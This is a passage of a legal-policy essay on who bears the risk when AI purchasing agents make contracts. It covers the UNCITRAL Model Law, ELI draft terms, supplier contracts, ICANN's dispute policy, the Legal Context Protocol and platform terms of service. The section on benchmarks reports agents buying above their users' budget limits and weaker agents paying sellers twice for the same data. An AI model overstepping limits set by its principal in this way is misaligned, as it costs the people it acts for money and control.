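None of the options gives the fan company the 1,000 motors it probably wants. The exceptions release a party from the effects of the whole action, so the buyer gets either 10,000 motors or none. The parties would have to add their own clause reducing an excessive order to the limit.

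### The default in the UN model law

The European draft is meant to give companies by contract what the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting would give them by statute. UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law takes effect only where a state enacts it.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The order for 10,000 motors would therefore be attributed to the fan company. Where it is unclear who "uses" a system, for example because a platform runs it, the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

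Attribution determines only whose act the order was. Ordinary contract law and Article 8 of the Model Law determine whether the buyer can avoid the consequences. Under Article 8, the seller may not rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The seller in the example signed a contract with a 1,000-unit limit, so it probably should have known. If the limit had existed only in the buyer's software and the buyer had ordered 8,000 motors the previous spring, the seller could probably rely on the order.

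Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law is optional. UNCITRAL put it in square brackets because some participants thought existing law could deal with unexpected outcomes and that a special rule might interfere with it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the article as what the Model Law provides, without mentioning that a legislature can leave it out. Its point that with AI "the unexpected is to be expected" is still a good objection to the test of reasonableness.

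The firm describes a Singapore case that shows how hard it can be to undo a mistaken automated trade without Article 8. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform that lost access to outside price data. Its customers' programs then traded with the program of a trader, B2C2, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that a human trader would have seen the mistake. The courts treated the programs as machines and considered what the programmer had known, and Quoine lost. Under Article 8, the test is instead what the party relying on the trade ought to have known, which gives the party disputing it a better chance, at least where the price is absurd.

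Options A, C and D, three of the four exceptions in the European draft, apply regardless of what the seller knew, while Option B requires the seller's consent. These three therefore protect the user of an agent more than the Model Law does, even though the draft is supposed to reflect the Model Law. The drafters cite Article 7 as the source of their attribution clause but don't mention Article 8. They would do better to borrow Article 8's second condition, which puts the loss on the seller only when the seller had a chance to prevent it.

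Options A, C and D are also in some tension with Article 7 itself. It forbids denying attribution solely because an outcome was unexpected, and these options release a party on more or less that ground. A seller in a country that had enacted Article 7 might challenge the exception on this basis. The challenge should fail, because the guide encourages parties to agree on who bears the risk of unexpected outputs, but a sentence in the contract could remove the doubt.

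### What the clauses leave to legislation

In the validity clause, both parties promise not to challenge a contract solely because no human supervised the system that made it. The drafters concede in their comments that "a contract term cannot determine the legal validity" of a contract made this way. If the governing law required a human decision, the promise would not satisfy that requirement, just as a council's statement that it had the power to make swaps did not give it that power. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already rules out that challenge, so the clause matters more in countries without such a rule.

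The drafters also acknowledge that their attribution clause works only between the parties and "would not affect any third party interests". Suppose the fan company's agent had already resold 4,000 of the motors by the time anyone noticed. The fan company and the motor supplier can agree that the original order had no effect, but the customers are not parties to that agreement and can still hold the fan company to its sales.

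Another gap is that the first phase covers only business contracts. The drafters note that the terms would need changes for consumers, whom the law protects from unfair terms. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in 2025, is a model for legislation. It covers both the contract under which a consumer gets a digital assistant and the purchases the assistant makes.

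An interim proposal from that project shows why it was aimed at legislators. The proposal, set out in seminar slides published by the University of Reading (2023), would have given consumers a right to use digital assistants to make contracts with traders. Terms restricting that right would not have bound consumers, and traders could not have designed their websites to keep assistants out. No model contract could achieve this, because a trader who wants to exclude agents would not sign it.

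### Getting companies to use them

The European Law Institute (ELI) now expects to finish its model terms for automated contracting in March 2027, according to its project page, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. An earlier version of the page gave November 2026. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* reports that since July 2026 a group of experts has been helping the Commission develop its own model terms for AI contracting. ELI is due to speak at the Commission's first webinar on those terms on December 9, so the two sets may converge. If they don't, companies will have to choose between two new, voluntary standards. The EU has also considered putting the UN Model Law into legislation, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

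The number of choices in the draft is a bigger obstacle. It has four kinds of eligible system, three definitions of an unexpected outcome, four treatments of ineligible systems (counting the extra paragraph) and four exceptions to attribution. That makes 192 possible versions, although some combinations make little sense. Kahan and Klausner showed that much of the value of a shared contract comes from other people using it, and a court ruling on Option C would be little help to companies that chose Option B. By contrast, the printed text of the ISDA form is the same for everyone, so the *Lomas* ruling on one clause mattered to nearly all its users.

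The drafters could keep the options and name a default. The phrase "ELI terms 2027" would then have a complete meaning in a contract, as "FOB Houston, Incoterms 2020" does, and an agent could check for a short label more reliably than it could compare paragraphs.

### The contract with the agent's supplier

The fan company also has a contract with the software company that supplied its agent. If it has to pay for the 9,000 motors it didn't want, it will try to recover $180,000 under that contract. The Model Law and the European terms for business deals do not regulate that claim.

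GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* announced a free standard form for this second contract in October 2025. An MSA, or master services agreement, covers all the work a supplier does for a customer. GitLaw, a legal-documents company, adapted the form from the software agreement and AI addendum of Common Paper, another publisher of standard contracts. In the announcement, the head of a company called Paid says the form was needed because existing software contracts do not specify who is liable when an agent that books meetings or writes code gets something wrong.

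GitLaw's form puts most of the responsibility on the customer. It classes the agent as a "sophisticated tool" and leaves the customer fully responsible for business decisions, including those based on the agent's recommendations. GitLaw advises suppliers to cap damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, to exclude lost profits, and to warn that the agent's output may be wrong. Under such a cap, a customer paying $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, and it would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is hard after those warnings. The supplier takes on some risk, such as claims that the agent's output infringes somebody's copyright.

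This contract is sensible for a start-up, because one customer's loss might exceed the value of the whole business. But GitLaw wrote it for companies that build agents, which are nearly always the sellers, whereas the swap dealers had to accept the terms of their own form as both buyers and sellers.

Negotiated contracts are much the same unless the customer is large. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers typically provide agents "as is", and the customer may bear the loss even if it set the agent up correctly. Standard indemnities rarely cover harm to others, such as when an agent sends a wrong order to the customer's own supplier. Contracts usually exclude liability for the losses an agent is most likely to cause, including lost revenue and deleted data. The customer may also have no right to see the agent's logs, which it would need to prove that the order for 10,000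 motors was a malfunction.

Contract terms may be shifting in favor of the biggest customers. Shelkey (2026), who leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that sophisticated buyers now ask for audit rights, accuracy thresholds and liability tied to results. Shelkey sees more deals with such commitments, at least where the AI does critical work, although suppliers are resisting some of them. Both firms describe what their lawyers see in practice and do not count contracts.

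There is even less evidence that companies use the new standard forms. GitLaw gives no figures for how many companies have signed its form, and the ELI terms are still a draft. The dominant standard for agents is therefore probably the old software contract, which suppliers had on file and which already put most of the risk on the customer. It spread without any committee, and customers who want better terms must each negotiate their own.

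### How often agents break their limits

Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which shopping agents bought phones for well over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. If those figures were typical, companies would often need the attribution clause.

They appear to come from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine AI models bargained with one another as buyers and sellers in simulated negotiations over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each buyer agent knew the retail price and was told to reject any deal above its budget. The researchers tried five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost.

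Across all the budgets, the rate of deals above budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Most of the others were between about 0.5% and 5%, so the law firm's 10% is close to the rate for the worst model, not for agents in general. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. The failures came when the researchers deliberately gave the agent too little money for an ordinary purchase and it should have walked away.

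Some agents also made bad deals without breaking a limit. When given a generous budget, several agents revealed it to the seller and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers using a weak model against a strong seller paid about 2% more than buyers using a strong model. A clause on unexpected outcomes would rarely help these users, because the agents had stayed within their settings.

Newer models are better at obeying limits. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. In a third of these, no deal was possible unless someone broke a price limit. Seven models never broke their own limit, went outside the permitted price range or made an invalid move. The worst model did at least one of these in 2.06% of its negotiations.

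A model with a perfect test score could still break its limit many times when used at scale. A model that breaks its limit once in 600 negotiations would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,800 without a breach. At that rate, a company whose agents place 60,000 orders a year could face about 100 orders that break the limit.

In November 2026, Chen, Hsieh and Fu tested agents with tiny real payments through x402 (*Agent Money Benchmark*, 2026). They have a commercial interest because they work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the agents to their models, but they checked the payments automatically against the sellers' quotes. Three of 12 models completed 79 of 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget error. The weaker models were easy to cheat. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude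 Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

A limit of 1,000 motors per order would not prevent this kind of error, because a duplicate order for 1,000 is within the limit. Companies would also need a limit on the weekly total. In addition, the sellers who set such traps are unlikely to have signed a framework agreement with their victims. The European terms therefore suit a rarer but more expensive problem, a large mistake between two companies that trust each other enough to sign a contract.

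### Contracts that software can check

The European clauses take effect after an agent has made a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI*, the 2026 paper quoted earlier, instead proposes building the contract into the system that runs the agent, a design it calls the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

Under AULA, each agent is registered as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument", a contract or similar document that software can read, is cryptographically attached to the agent, and the system evaluates it each time the agent acts. If the instrument limited orders to 1,000 motors, the system could stop the order for 10,000 before it reached the seller. The company could also revoke the agent's authority altogether. The instrument can include a clause incorporating the legislation and court decisions that apply to the act at that moment.

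The registry would help a seller who cannot tell whose agent placed an order. But the paper overstates the case when it argues that any legal and economic system that includes autonomous machines must first have infrastructure of this kind. Currency traders have used automated orders for years, and the English judges who decided CFH's claim against Merrill Lynch had no trouble deciding whose orders they were. Article 7 of the Model Law can be applied without a registry when a company admits that the agent was its own.

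Software can easily check a contract term that is a number. AULA also provides for "semantic evaluation", presumably for terms that need interpretation, such as what it was "reasonable to expect". A system that interprets such a term can make the same kind of mistake as the agent it supervises.

Court decisions are even harder for a program to handle. In 2010, a program applying section 2(a)(iii) of the ISDA Master Agreement would have had to allow for New York and English courts treating the clause differently. It would also have had to follow one side in a dispute between English judges that the Court of Appeal did not settle until 2012. Such a program would have been useful for blocking the payment and calling a lawyer, but not for deciding the legal question.

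The designers acknowledge several of these problems, including the drafting of the instruments and the liability that remains under the common law. They also say the design still needs empirical validation, so there are no figures to compare with the failure rates of agents that work without it.

The two companies in the motor example could get much of the benefit now, without a registry, because both know the limit they signed. The buyer's ordering system can block any order above 1,000 units, and the seller's can reject one. A registry matters more when the parties are strangers, but a voluntary registry does not cover those who don't join, which the paper lists as the problem of participants outside the framework. One solution the paper discusses is to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. A company can already refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but only a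 legislature could impose that condition on everyone.

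## Dispute rules attached to a network: domain names and the Legal Context Protocol

A private body that controls a registry people cannot do without can impose a condition on nearly everyone without a legislature. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the internet's system of names. Anyone who registers a web address ending in .com, .net or .org has to accept a dispute procedure that ICANN adopted in 1999, which allows a private panel to take a name away from someone on another continent.

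In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association helped launch a standard for attaching legal terms to purchases by AI agents. The standard has no registry behind it, and the history of domain names suggests how much a registry adds.

### How a registrant in Lagos comes to be bound

People buy domain names from registrars, companies that ICANN accredits. Accredited registrars must apply ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (UDRP, 1999), and they incorporate it by reference into each customer's contract. The policy therefore refers to the customer as "you" and the registrar as "we".

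Say a man in Lagos buys a domain name from a registrar in Arizona, and a shoe company in Paris thinks the name copies its trademark. The company has no contract with him, but it can bring him before a panel because he promised the registrar that he would answer complaints from third parties. Card networks bind shops through a similar chain of contracts. The domain name policy also follows the rule that a contract may benefit outsiders but not impose duties on them. The shoe company takes on duties only if it files a complaint, and it must then accept that the registrant may sue it in a particular court.

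The company has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that he registered it and is using it in bad faith. Buying the name mainly to sell it to the company for more than it cost him is evidence of bad faith, and so is using it to lure the company's customers to his own site. He can defend himself by showing that he was honestly trading under the name before he heard of the dispute, or that people commonly know him by it.

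If the company wins, the panel can cancel the registration or transfer the name. It can't award damages.

### Who wins

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, is the busiest provider of panels. It handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO counts more than 80,000 cases over 25 years, including some under the separate policies of national domains.

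Complainants nearly always win. In the second quarter of 2025, 94.2% of the outcomes in GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) were transfers, and about 5% were denials. As with the film boards of the 1920s, a lopsided record doesn't prove bias, because trademark owners pay the fees and have little reason to bring weak cases. But the complainant chooses the provider, so a provider with a reputation for siding with registrants would lose business. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that complainants won about 83% of cases before a single panelist and 60% before three. Part of that gap is probably because registrants must pay half the fees if they ask for three panelists, and are more likely to ask when they have a good defence.

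### Courts that start again

Either side can go to court before or after the panel decides. If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the name, unless the registrant shows within that time that he has sued the complainant. Mondaq's *ICANN Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy*, an early article, left open how much weight a court would give to the panel's view.

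American courts soon decided not to defer to the panels' decisions. Jay Sallen of Massachusetts had registered corinthians.com. A company that held rights in the name of the Brazilian football club Corinthians complained, and a WIPO panel ordered the transfer. In *Sallen v. Corinthians Licenciamentos* (2001), a federal appeals court held that Sallen could ask a court to declare his registration lawful under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, which Congress had passed in November 1999, a month after ICANN approved the final documents for its domain name dispute policy. If the court's reading of the Act conflicted with the panel's reading of the policy, the court's would prevail.

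Barcelona's city council won barcelona.com before a panel in 2000 and won again in a federal trial court, which applied Spanish trademark law. In *Barcelona.com, Inc. v. Excelentísimo Ayuntamiento de Barcelona* (2003), another appeals court reversed the trial court and gave the panel's decision no deference. It held that American law applied and that anyone was free to use a city's name only to describe the place.

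Both rulings depend on the 1999 Act, which gives a registrant who loses a name the right to sue for it. In 2015 an English judge held that ICANN's policy creates no such right by itself, so a registrant in England needs some other claim against the complainant. A third American appeals court held in 2003 that panel proceedings are not arbitration under federal law, so a court can reopen a panel's decision much more easily than an arbitrator's award.

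### What ICANN's position added

A panel decision may be weak in court, but it is unusually easy to carry out. An exporter with an arbitration award has to find the loser's assets and ask a local court to seize them under the New York Convention. The shoe company only needs the registrar to change a database entry, wherever the registrant lives. Most registrants who lose probably don't sue, since a lawsuit costs far more than most names are worth.

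ICANN can also change existing contracts without collecting signatures. A registrar may modify the policy only with ICANN's permission. The new version binds current customers 30 days after the registrar posts it, even in disputes that arose earlier. A customer who objects can only cancel the name, without a refund. ISDA, by contrast, needed each firm's signature on its LIBOR protocol.

No legislature wrote the policy, but a government gave ICANN its position. The US Commerce Department, which controlled the naming system, recognised ICANN in 1998 and kept a supervisory role until 2016. The US government also called on WIPO to study trademark disputes, and WIPO's 1999 report recommended a mandatory procedure for clear cases of abuse. ICANN did not have the same control over national domains. A few, including .tv, chose to adopt the policy, while others, such as .uk, have their own rules.

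The policy relies on courts, which is a problem for intergovernmental bodies because they would have to give up legal immunities to file a complaint. CADE's *ICANN seeks input on dispute rules for IGOs and INGOs* reports that, under a draft ICANN published in June 2026, they would not have to accept a court's jurisdiction. A registrant could challenge the result through arbitration instead. ICANN was still considering public comments in September, according to its *Summary Report* (2026).

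### A fixed address for the terms

Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, gives an example of the problem that the new standard for AI agents addresses. A company's purchasing agent buys an AI training dataset from a supplier in India in a few seconds, without human review. Days later, the company finds that half the files are corrupted. It can prove that it paid, but not which terms applied, whether the supplier has changed them since, or where to bring a claim.

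On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol. It is a technical protocol that works alongside payment protocols such as x402 and AP2. With all its features in use, the purchase would go like this:

1. The supplier puts a small file on its website, at an address that is the same on every site. The file needs only one entry, a link to the supplier's terms. In the draft Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, those terms have to be a separate document that an agent can download.
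2. The supplier adds a fingerprint of the terms, which is a hash like the ones that reveal changes to an AP2 checkout.
3. The supplier can also name the governing law and the court or arbitration service that will hear disputes.
4. When the agent asks to buy, the supplier's offer includes the fingerprint. The agent downloads the terms, calculates the fingerprint itself and stops if the two don't match.
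5. The agent saves a copy of the terms, signs them if the supplier requires it, and pays. The record of the payment carries the fingerprint.

If the company later complains about the files, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its saved copy of the terms and compare it with the one in the payment record, so the supplier can't substitute newer terms.

Most of this is optional. The designers describe four levels, and a seller can stop at the first.

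| Level | What the seller provides | What a party can show later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | a link to the terms | its own saved copy, which the other side may dispute |
| 2. Provable | a fingerprint | which terms the seller offered |
| 3. Signed | a request for a digital signature | that the holder of a key accepted those terms |
| 4. Integrated | links to services such as arbitration or escrow | where to take the dispute |

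### What a fingerprint cannot settle

The protocol standardises where an agent finds the terms and how the parties prove them later, but each seller still sets its own terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the standard "does not make an agreement enforceable". The record helps the buyer if the Indian supplier's terms promise usable files, but it helps the supplier if they offer the data "as is", because the buyer can no longer argue about which terms applied.

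At the first level, the designers treat an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented to them, much like a person who clicks "I agree". A court could still ask whether the agent's principal had a fair chance to see an unusual clause. A predictable address for the terms makes it easier for the seller to show that the principal did, so harsh terms may become somewhat easier to enforce against buyers who use agents. But an agent that can find the terms can also reject them, which few people do at a checkout.

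Proof of the terms also helps little against a seller who has disappeared. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (2026), Fisher and McCormack, who run Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, warn that payment from a pure cryptocurrency wallet leaves no identifiable person behind the deal. They argue for four layers of evidence: who the human is, which organisation they represent, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. The Legal Context Protocol mainly supplies evidence of what the parties agreed. It identifies the seller by its website's security certificate, which shows who controls the domain name but not necessarily which company to sue.

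PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the standard halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association describes the standard as an audit trail that does not block deals, and its description is more reliable because it helps run the standard. A company can still program its agent to ask for approval, but that safeguard comes from the company's settings rather than the standard.

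The American Arbitration Association has an interest in how the standard develops. An early copy of the Legal Context Protocol draft named the association's commercial arbitration rules in its example of a dispute clause, while later pages use a placeholder. In the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, says that sellers need not include a dispute clause and that the association has no commercial stake in the number of transactions. But the association does charge for arbitrations, so removing its name from the example was sensible.

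Arbitration would be too expensive for most of what agents buy. *Level 4* of the draft Legal Context Protocol acknowledges this for large numbers of cheap purchases and suggests that a trusted intermediary compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time the payment settles.

### Support without much use

According to the press release reproduced in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026), seventeen organisations joined as founding contributors, including Google, IBM, the online furniture retailer Wayfair and the stablecoin issuer Circle. Seven of the seventeen develop or promote blockchains, although the standard doesn't require one. Four Pillars points out that the list doesn't include OpenAI, Stripe or Coinbase, which are behind some of the most important commerce and payment protocols.

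There is little public evidence that sellers use the standard. No contributor quoted in the press release mentions having published a terms file, and the software company UiPath says only that it looks forward "to exploring its application". Four Pillars thinks wide use may depend on whether the association can prove that the record carries legal force in an actual dispute. The launch materials cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. But agents make few purchases today, so most sellers have no disputes in which the record could help.

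*ADP* (2025), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, is another attempt besides the Legal Context Protocol. It sets out a format for the disputes themselves, including machine-readable arbitration awards. The IETF treats such drafts as working documents, which expire after six months unless someone renews them.

### The argument that courts are coming

McCormack and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for building this kind of infrastructure in an April 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. The paper argues that judges and regulators will have to decide disputes over agents' deals whether or not the industry prepares for them, and that they will use doctrines developed for people, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI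 Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the paper also argues that the market is unlikely to fix this through normal evolution, so the companies building agent commerce should do it deliberately.

The paper's main example is a manufacturer whose misconfigured purchasing agent completes 12,000 deals with hundreds of suppliers over one weekend. In each, it accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover claims against the supplier, even when the supplier's own conduct caused them. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. In law, a principal who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal ratifies it, so the deal is treated as authorised from the start. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the manufacturer has already ratified most of the deals.

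That conclusion is probably too confident. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal who ratifies a deal without knowing the important facts generally isn't bound by it, and nobody at the manufacturer had read the clause. The suppliers would answer that the manufacturer had the terms and chose not to read them. If the court treats the agent as a tool, ratification may not matter, because the manufacturer is responsible for what its tool did. The manufacturer could easily lose, but the suppliers would have to argue for that result.

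The Legal Context Protocol would not have prevented the error. It would have given every supplier good proof of the clause, which could make the manufacturer's position worse. McCormack says the standard does not address an agent's mistakes or lack of authority. The manufacturer would be better protected by having its software reject any clause of this kind, which is easier if the software can reliably find and read the terms.

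The prediction that courts will decide these cases is convincing, and they have begun to do so, as in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. It is less certain that they will decide them badly. On the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast in July 2026, Hoffman observed that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. Courts did this competently in the domain name cases, but a private procedure had already narrowed those disputes to three questions. Errors that agents repeat thousands of times may be harder for courts to handle, because each deal could involve different terms and a different country. McCormack and Hoffman's argument is well supported on this point, since a judge can't begin to group similar claims without knowing what each contract said.

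### Terms that the buyer proposes

Under the Legal Context Protocol, the seller publishes its terms and the agent accepts them or leaves. IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, reverses the roles for personal data. A person's software presents their privacy terms, and the website decides whether to agree.

Intelligence Briefing's *Your AI Agent Just Agreed to Something. Did You?* traces the standard, nicknamed MyTerms, to a long-running project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A non-profit called Customer Commons looks after it, following the example of Creative Commons, which wrote a few standard copyright licences that artists can choose from. MyTerms has five ready-made sets of terms. The strictest lets a site use data only to deliver the service, and others allow more sharing in return for more personalised service.

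MyTerms standardises the terms themselves, which the Legal Context Protocol leaves open. An agent would only need to recognise which of five fixed agreements was on offer, and a court's interpretation of one would help everyone who had used it. But the method for two agents to negotiate over the terms is still under development, and sites have little reason to accept them. Intelligence Briefing suggests that customers share better information with companies they trust. That may persuade a financial adviser, but a site that earns money by tracking visitors would lose income by accepting the terms.

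An earlier attempt to let users set the terms failed for this reason. From about 2010, web browsers could send sites a "Do Not Track" request, and most sites ignored it. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, did better in California because state law requires businesses to honour such requests. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2m to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. MyTerms will probably need a similar law, or an AI company willing to have its agents avoid sites that refuse its terms.

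### Who could make sellers comply

The American Arbitration Association has no power comparable to ICANN's, because nobody needs its permission to sell to an AI agent. A seller that ignores the Legal Context Protocol loses nothing today. McCormack expects the association to transfer the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. The transfer should reassure companies that distrust the founders, but it won't give anyone a reason to comply, because the foundation doesn't control access to buyers either.

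Four Pillars compares the standard with two files that websites can publish at a fixed address. The first tells search engines which pages to skip. Many sites have it, and it spread without a mandate because it cost almost nothing. The second gives security researchers a contact address, and its adoption remains uneven. A terms file costs just as little but is useful only if there is a dispute. Sellers with a strong position may also prefer terms that are hard to find.

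Several companies could supply the missing pressure to adopt the Legal Context Protocol. Mastercard already registers agents, and a card network could require every merchant that accepts agents' payments to publish its terms in this way. The company behind a popular shopping agent could have it skip sellers without the file. OpenAI and Stripe could build the requirement into their checkout protocol, which already has a place for a link to the seller's terms. So far, the Legal Context Protocol's *ACP Integration* only invites the checkout protocol's working group to publish guidance. Four Pillars warns that the owners of such protocols could instead add their own fingerprints and signatures, which would make the new standard unnecessary.

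Other firms are competing for the same position. On October 6, 2026, the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which it is developing with Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and other companies. It covers how an agent finds a business, signs in for a customer and gets permission to act. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money is made in services around an open standard, by whoever runs the search for businesses and sets the default permissions, since most customers will accept the defaults. Those firms would be much closer to ICANN's position than the arbitrators are.

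Such a gatekeeper could make the Legal Context Protocol nearly universal, but sellers' terms could remain as one-sided as before. ICANN required its registrars to adopt a specific dispute rule, which lists three things a complainant must prove and limits the remedy, whereas the protocol contains no such rule. Any firm powerful enough to require the file could also dictate the terms inside it. ICANN doesn't compete with the people who register names, but an AI company or card network would be writing rules for transactions it earns money from.

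## Terms of service that platforms write alone

An AI company could dictate terms to sellers without a shared standard, because large platforms already write their own terms of service and give every user the same text. The swap dealers of the 1980s needed a common form because each had its own and none could impose it on the others. A platform with millions of customers can impose its own terms, and it gets much of the network benefit of a shared form, since a court's reading of one customer's contract will usually apply to all the others. Agents may therefore end up working under whatever terms each platform posts.

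### Agreement by continued use

*Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), which the social network X posted on September 9, summarised changes that would take effect on October 9. Anyone who kept using X from that date agreed to the new terms. X (2025) had used the same method for terms that took effect in January, so users accepted two new versions within a year by continuing to use X.

American courts will enforce a change like this if users had fair notice of it. Talk America, a telephone company, posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, without telling its customer Joe Douglas. He kept using the service for four years. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that he had not agreed to the new terms, because customers have no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed the contract. X gave more notice of a change in 2024 than Talk America did. It displayed a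 banner on its terms pages for 30 days and sent users a prompt in the app, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*.

Someone whose agent reads and posts on X for them may never open the app and so never see the prompt. If the agent is a tool, its activity after October 9 is arguably the user's continued use. But that user, like Douglas, would not know about the new terms. A platform could avoid the dispute by pausing the agent until the account holder approves the new terms.

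Platforms rarely need to sue over a breach, because they can close the account or block the software. X does reserve the right to claim $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary. That matters to companies that copy posts in bulk, but an ordinary user whose agent misbehaves is much more likely to lose the account.

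### Who answers for the agent

X's January terms made users responsible for their "inputs, prompts, outputs", as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents. The October terms extend this to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". So if an AI feature on X sends abusive replies from a user's account, X can treat the replies as the user's own and suspend the account.

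The clause has no effect on outsiders. If one of the replies libels a neighbour, general law decides whom the neighbour can sue.

The European Law Institute's draft terms also attribute a system's actions to whoever uses it, but a company under those terms chooses its own system and can replace a bad one. X's clause covers software that X supplies. Holding users responsible for its actions is reasonable when they give careless instructions, since X can't know what they meant, but much less reasonable when the software malfunctions, because only X can fix it.

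Other AI companies also leave most of the risk with the user. In April 2026, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four companies warn that answers may be wrong, disclaim warranties and limit their liability. None accepts a duty to act in the user's interest, and paying for a higher tier generally doesn't change this. The table compares three of these companies with X.

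| Terms | How they treat responsibility |
|---|---|
| X, from October 2026 | the user is responsible for features that act autonomously |
| OpenAI, consumer | warnings and liability limits, with no denial that OpenAI is the user's agent |
| OpenAI, business | OpenAI and the customer are "independent contractors" and not each other's agents |
| Google, consumer | warnings and liability limits, including a warning not to rely on the service for medical, legal or financial advice |
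| xAI (Grok), consumer | warnings and liability limits |
| xAI, business | an express disclaimer like OpenAI's |

The OpenAI business terms use "agent" in its legal sense, in a clause meant to stop a customer from arguing that OpenAI itself owes the duties of a legal agent.

xAI belongs to the same corporate group as X, and its consumer terms work in much the same way. xAI's *Terms of Service* count use as agreement, reserve the right to make changes, and send most disputes to courts in two Texas counties.

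### Private regulation or an ordinary contract?

FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, argues that such terms amount to "private regulation delivered through contract". The platform drafts them without negotiation and can usually change them with whatever notice it chooses. A small merchant whose software depends on Amazon's interface for sellers can't bargain over the terms and may not be able to leave without serious harm to its business. In 2023 Twitter and Reddit changed the terms on which outside software could use their data, and both changes destroyed businesses that had relied on the old terms. In 2025 Meta also changed its terms, restricting AI companies' access to WhatsApp's business service.

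Different companies' terms can also conflict. Suppose a shopper's contract with an agent company allows automatic purchases, but the merchant's terms allow orders only from humans and the platform it sells on bans unapproved automation. If the purchase goes wrong, the dispute may depend on which contract applies. The merchant will often be worse off, because platforms typically require merchants to cover claims arising from their use of the platform. A merchant could therefore have to pay for harm done by an agent it didn't build or control.

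Defenders of the platforms reply that these are ordinary business contracts. Nobody has a right to sell through Amazon or post on X, and a merchant who dislikes the terms can refuse them. The platform owns the service and has a legitimate interest in deciding how software uses it. It may also need to act quickly, for example when criminals find a way to hijack shopping agents. ISDA had to wait for thousands of firms to sign its LIBOR protocol, and a platform that waited for similar agreement would leave its users exposed. American courts lean towards this view when both sides are businesses, because they assume a business can refuse the terms.

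Whether that assumption holds depends on how easily users can refuse the terms. A merchant can give up a platform that brings in a tenth of its sales, but not one that brings in nine-tenths. Consumers can switch chatbots easily, but Greenwood's survey suggests they would get much the same terms from another company. The argument that users may decline is therefore weakest on risk allocation, where all the main providers have made the same choice.

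The view that these terms are a form of regulation better supports giving platforms some of a regulator's procedural duties than having courts strike the terms down. The EU has imposed such duties since 2020 on platforms that connect businesses with consumers. A platform must give merchants at least 15 days' notice of a change and 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending the service altogether. A change made without the required notice is void. The rules don't limit what a platform may put in its terms. The European Commission proposed repealing the rules in November 2025 because newer laws overlap with them. FBT Gibbons finds no comparable general law in the United States.

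### Can Amazon shut out a customer's agent?

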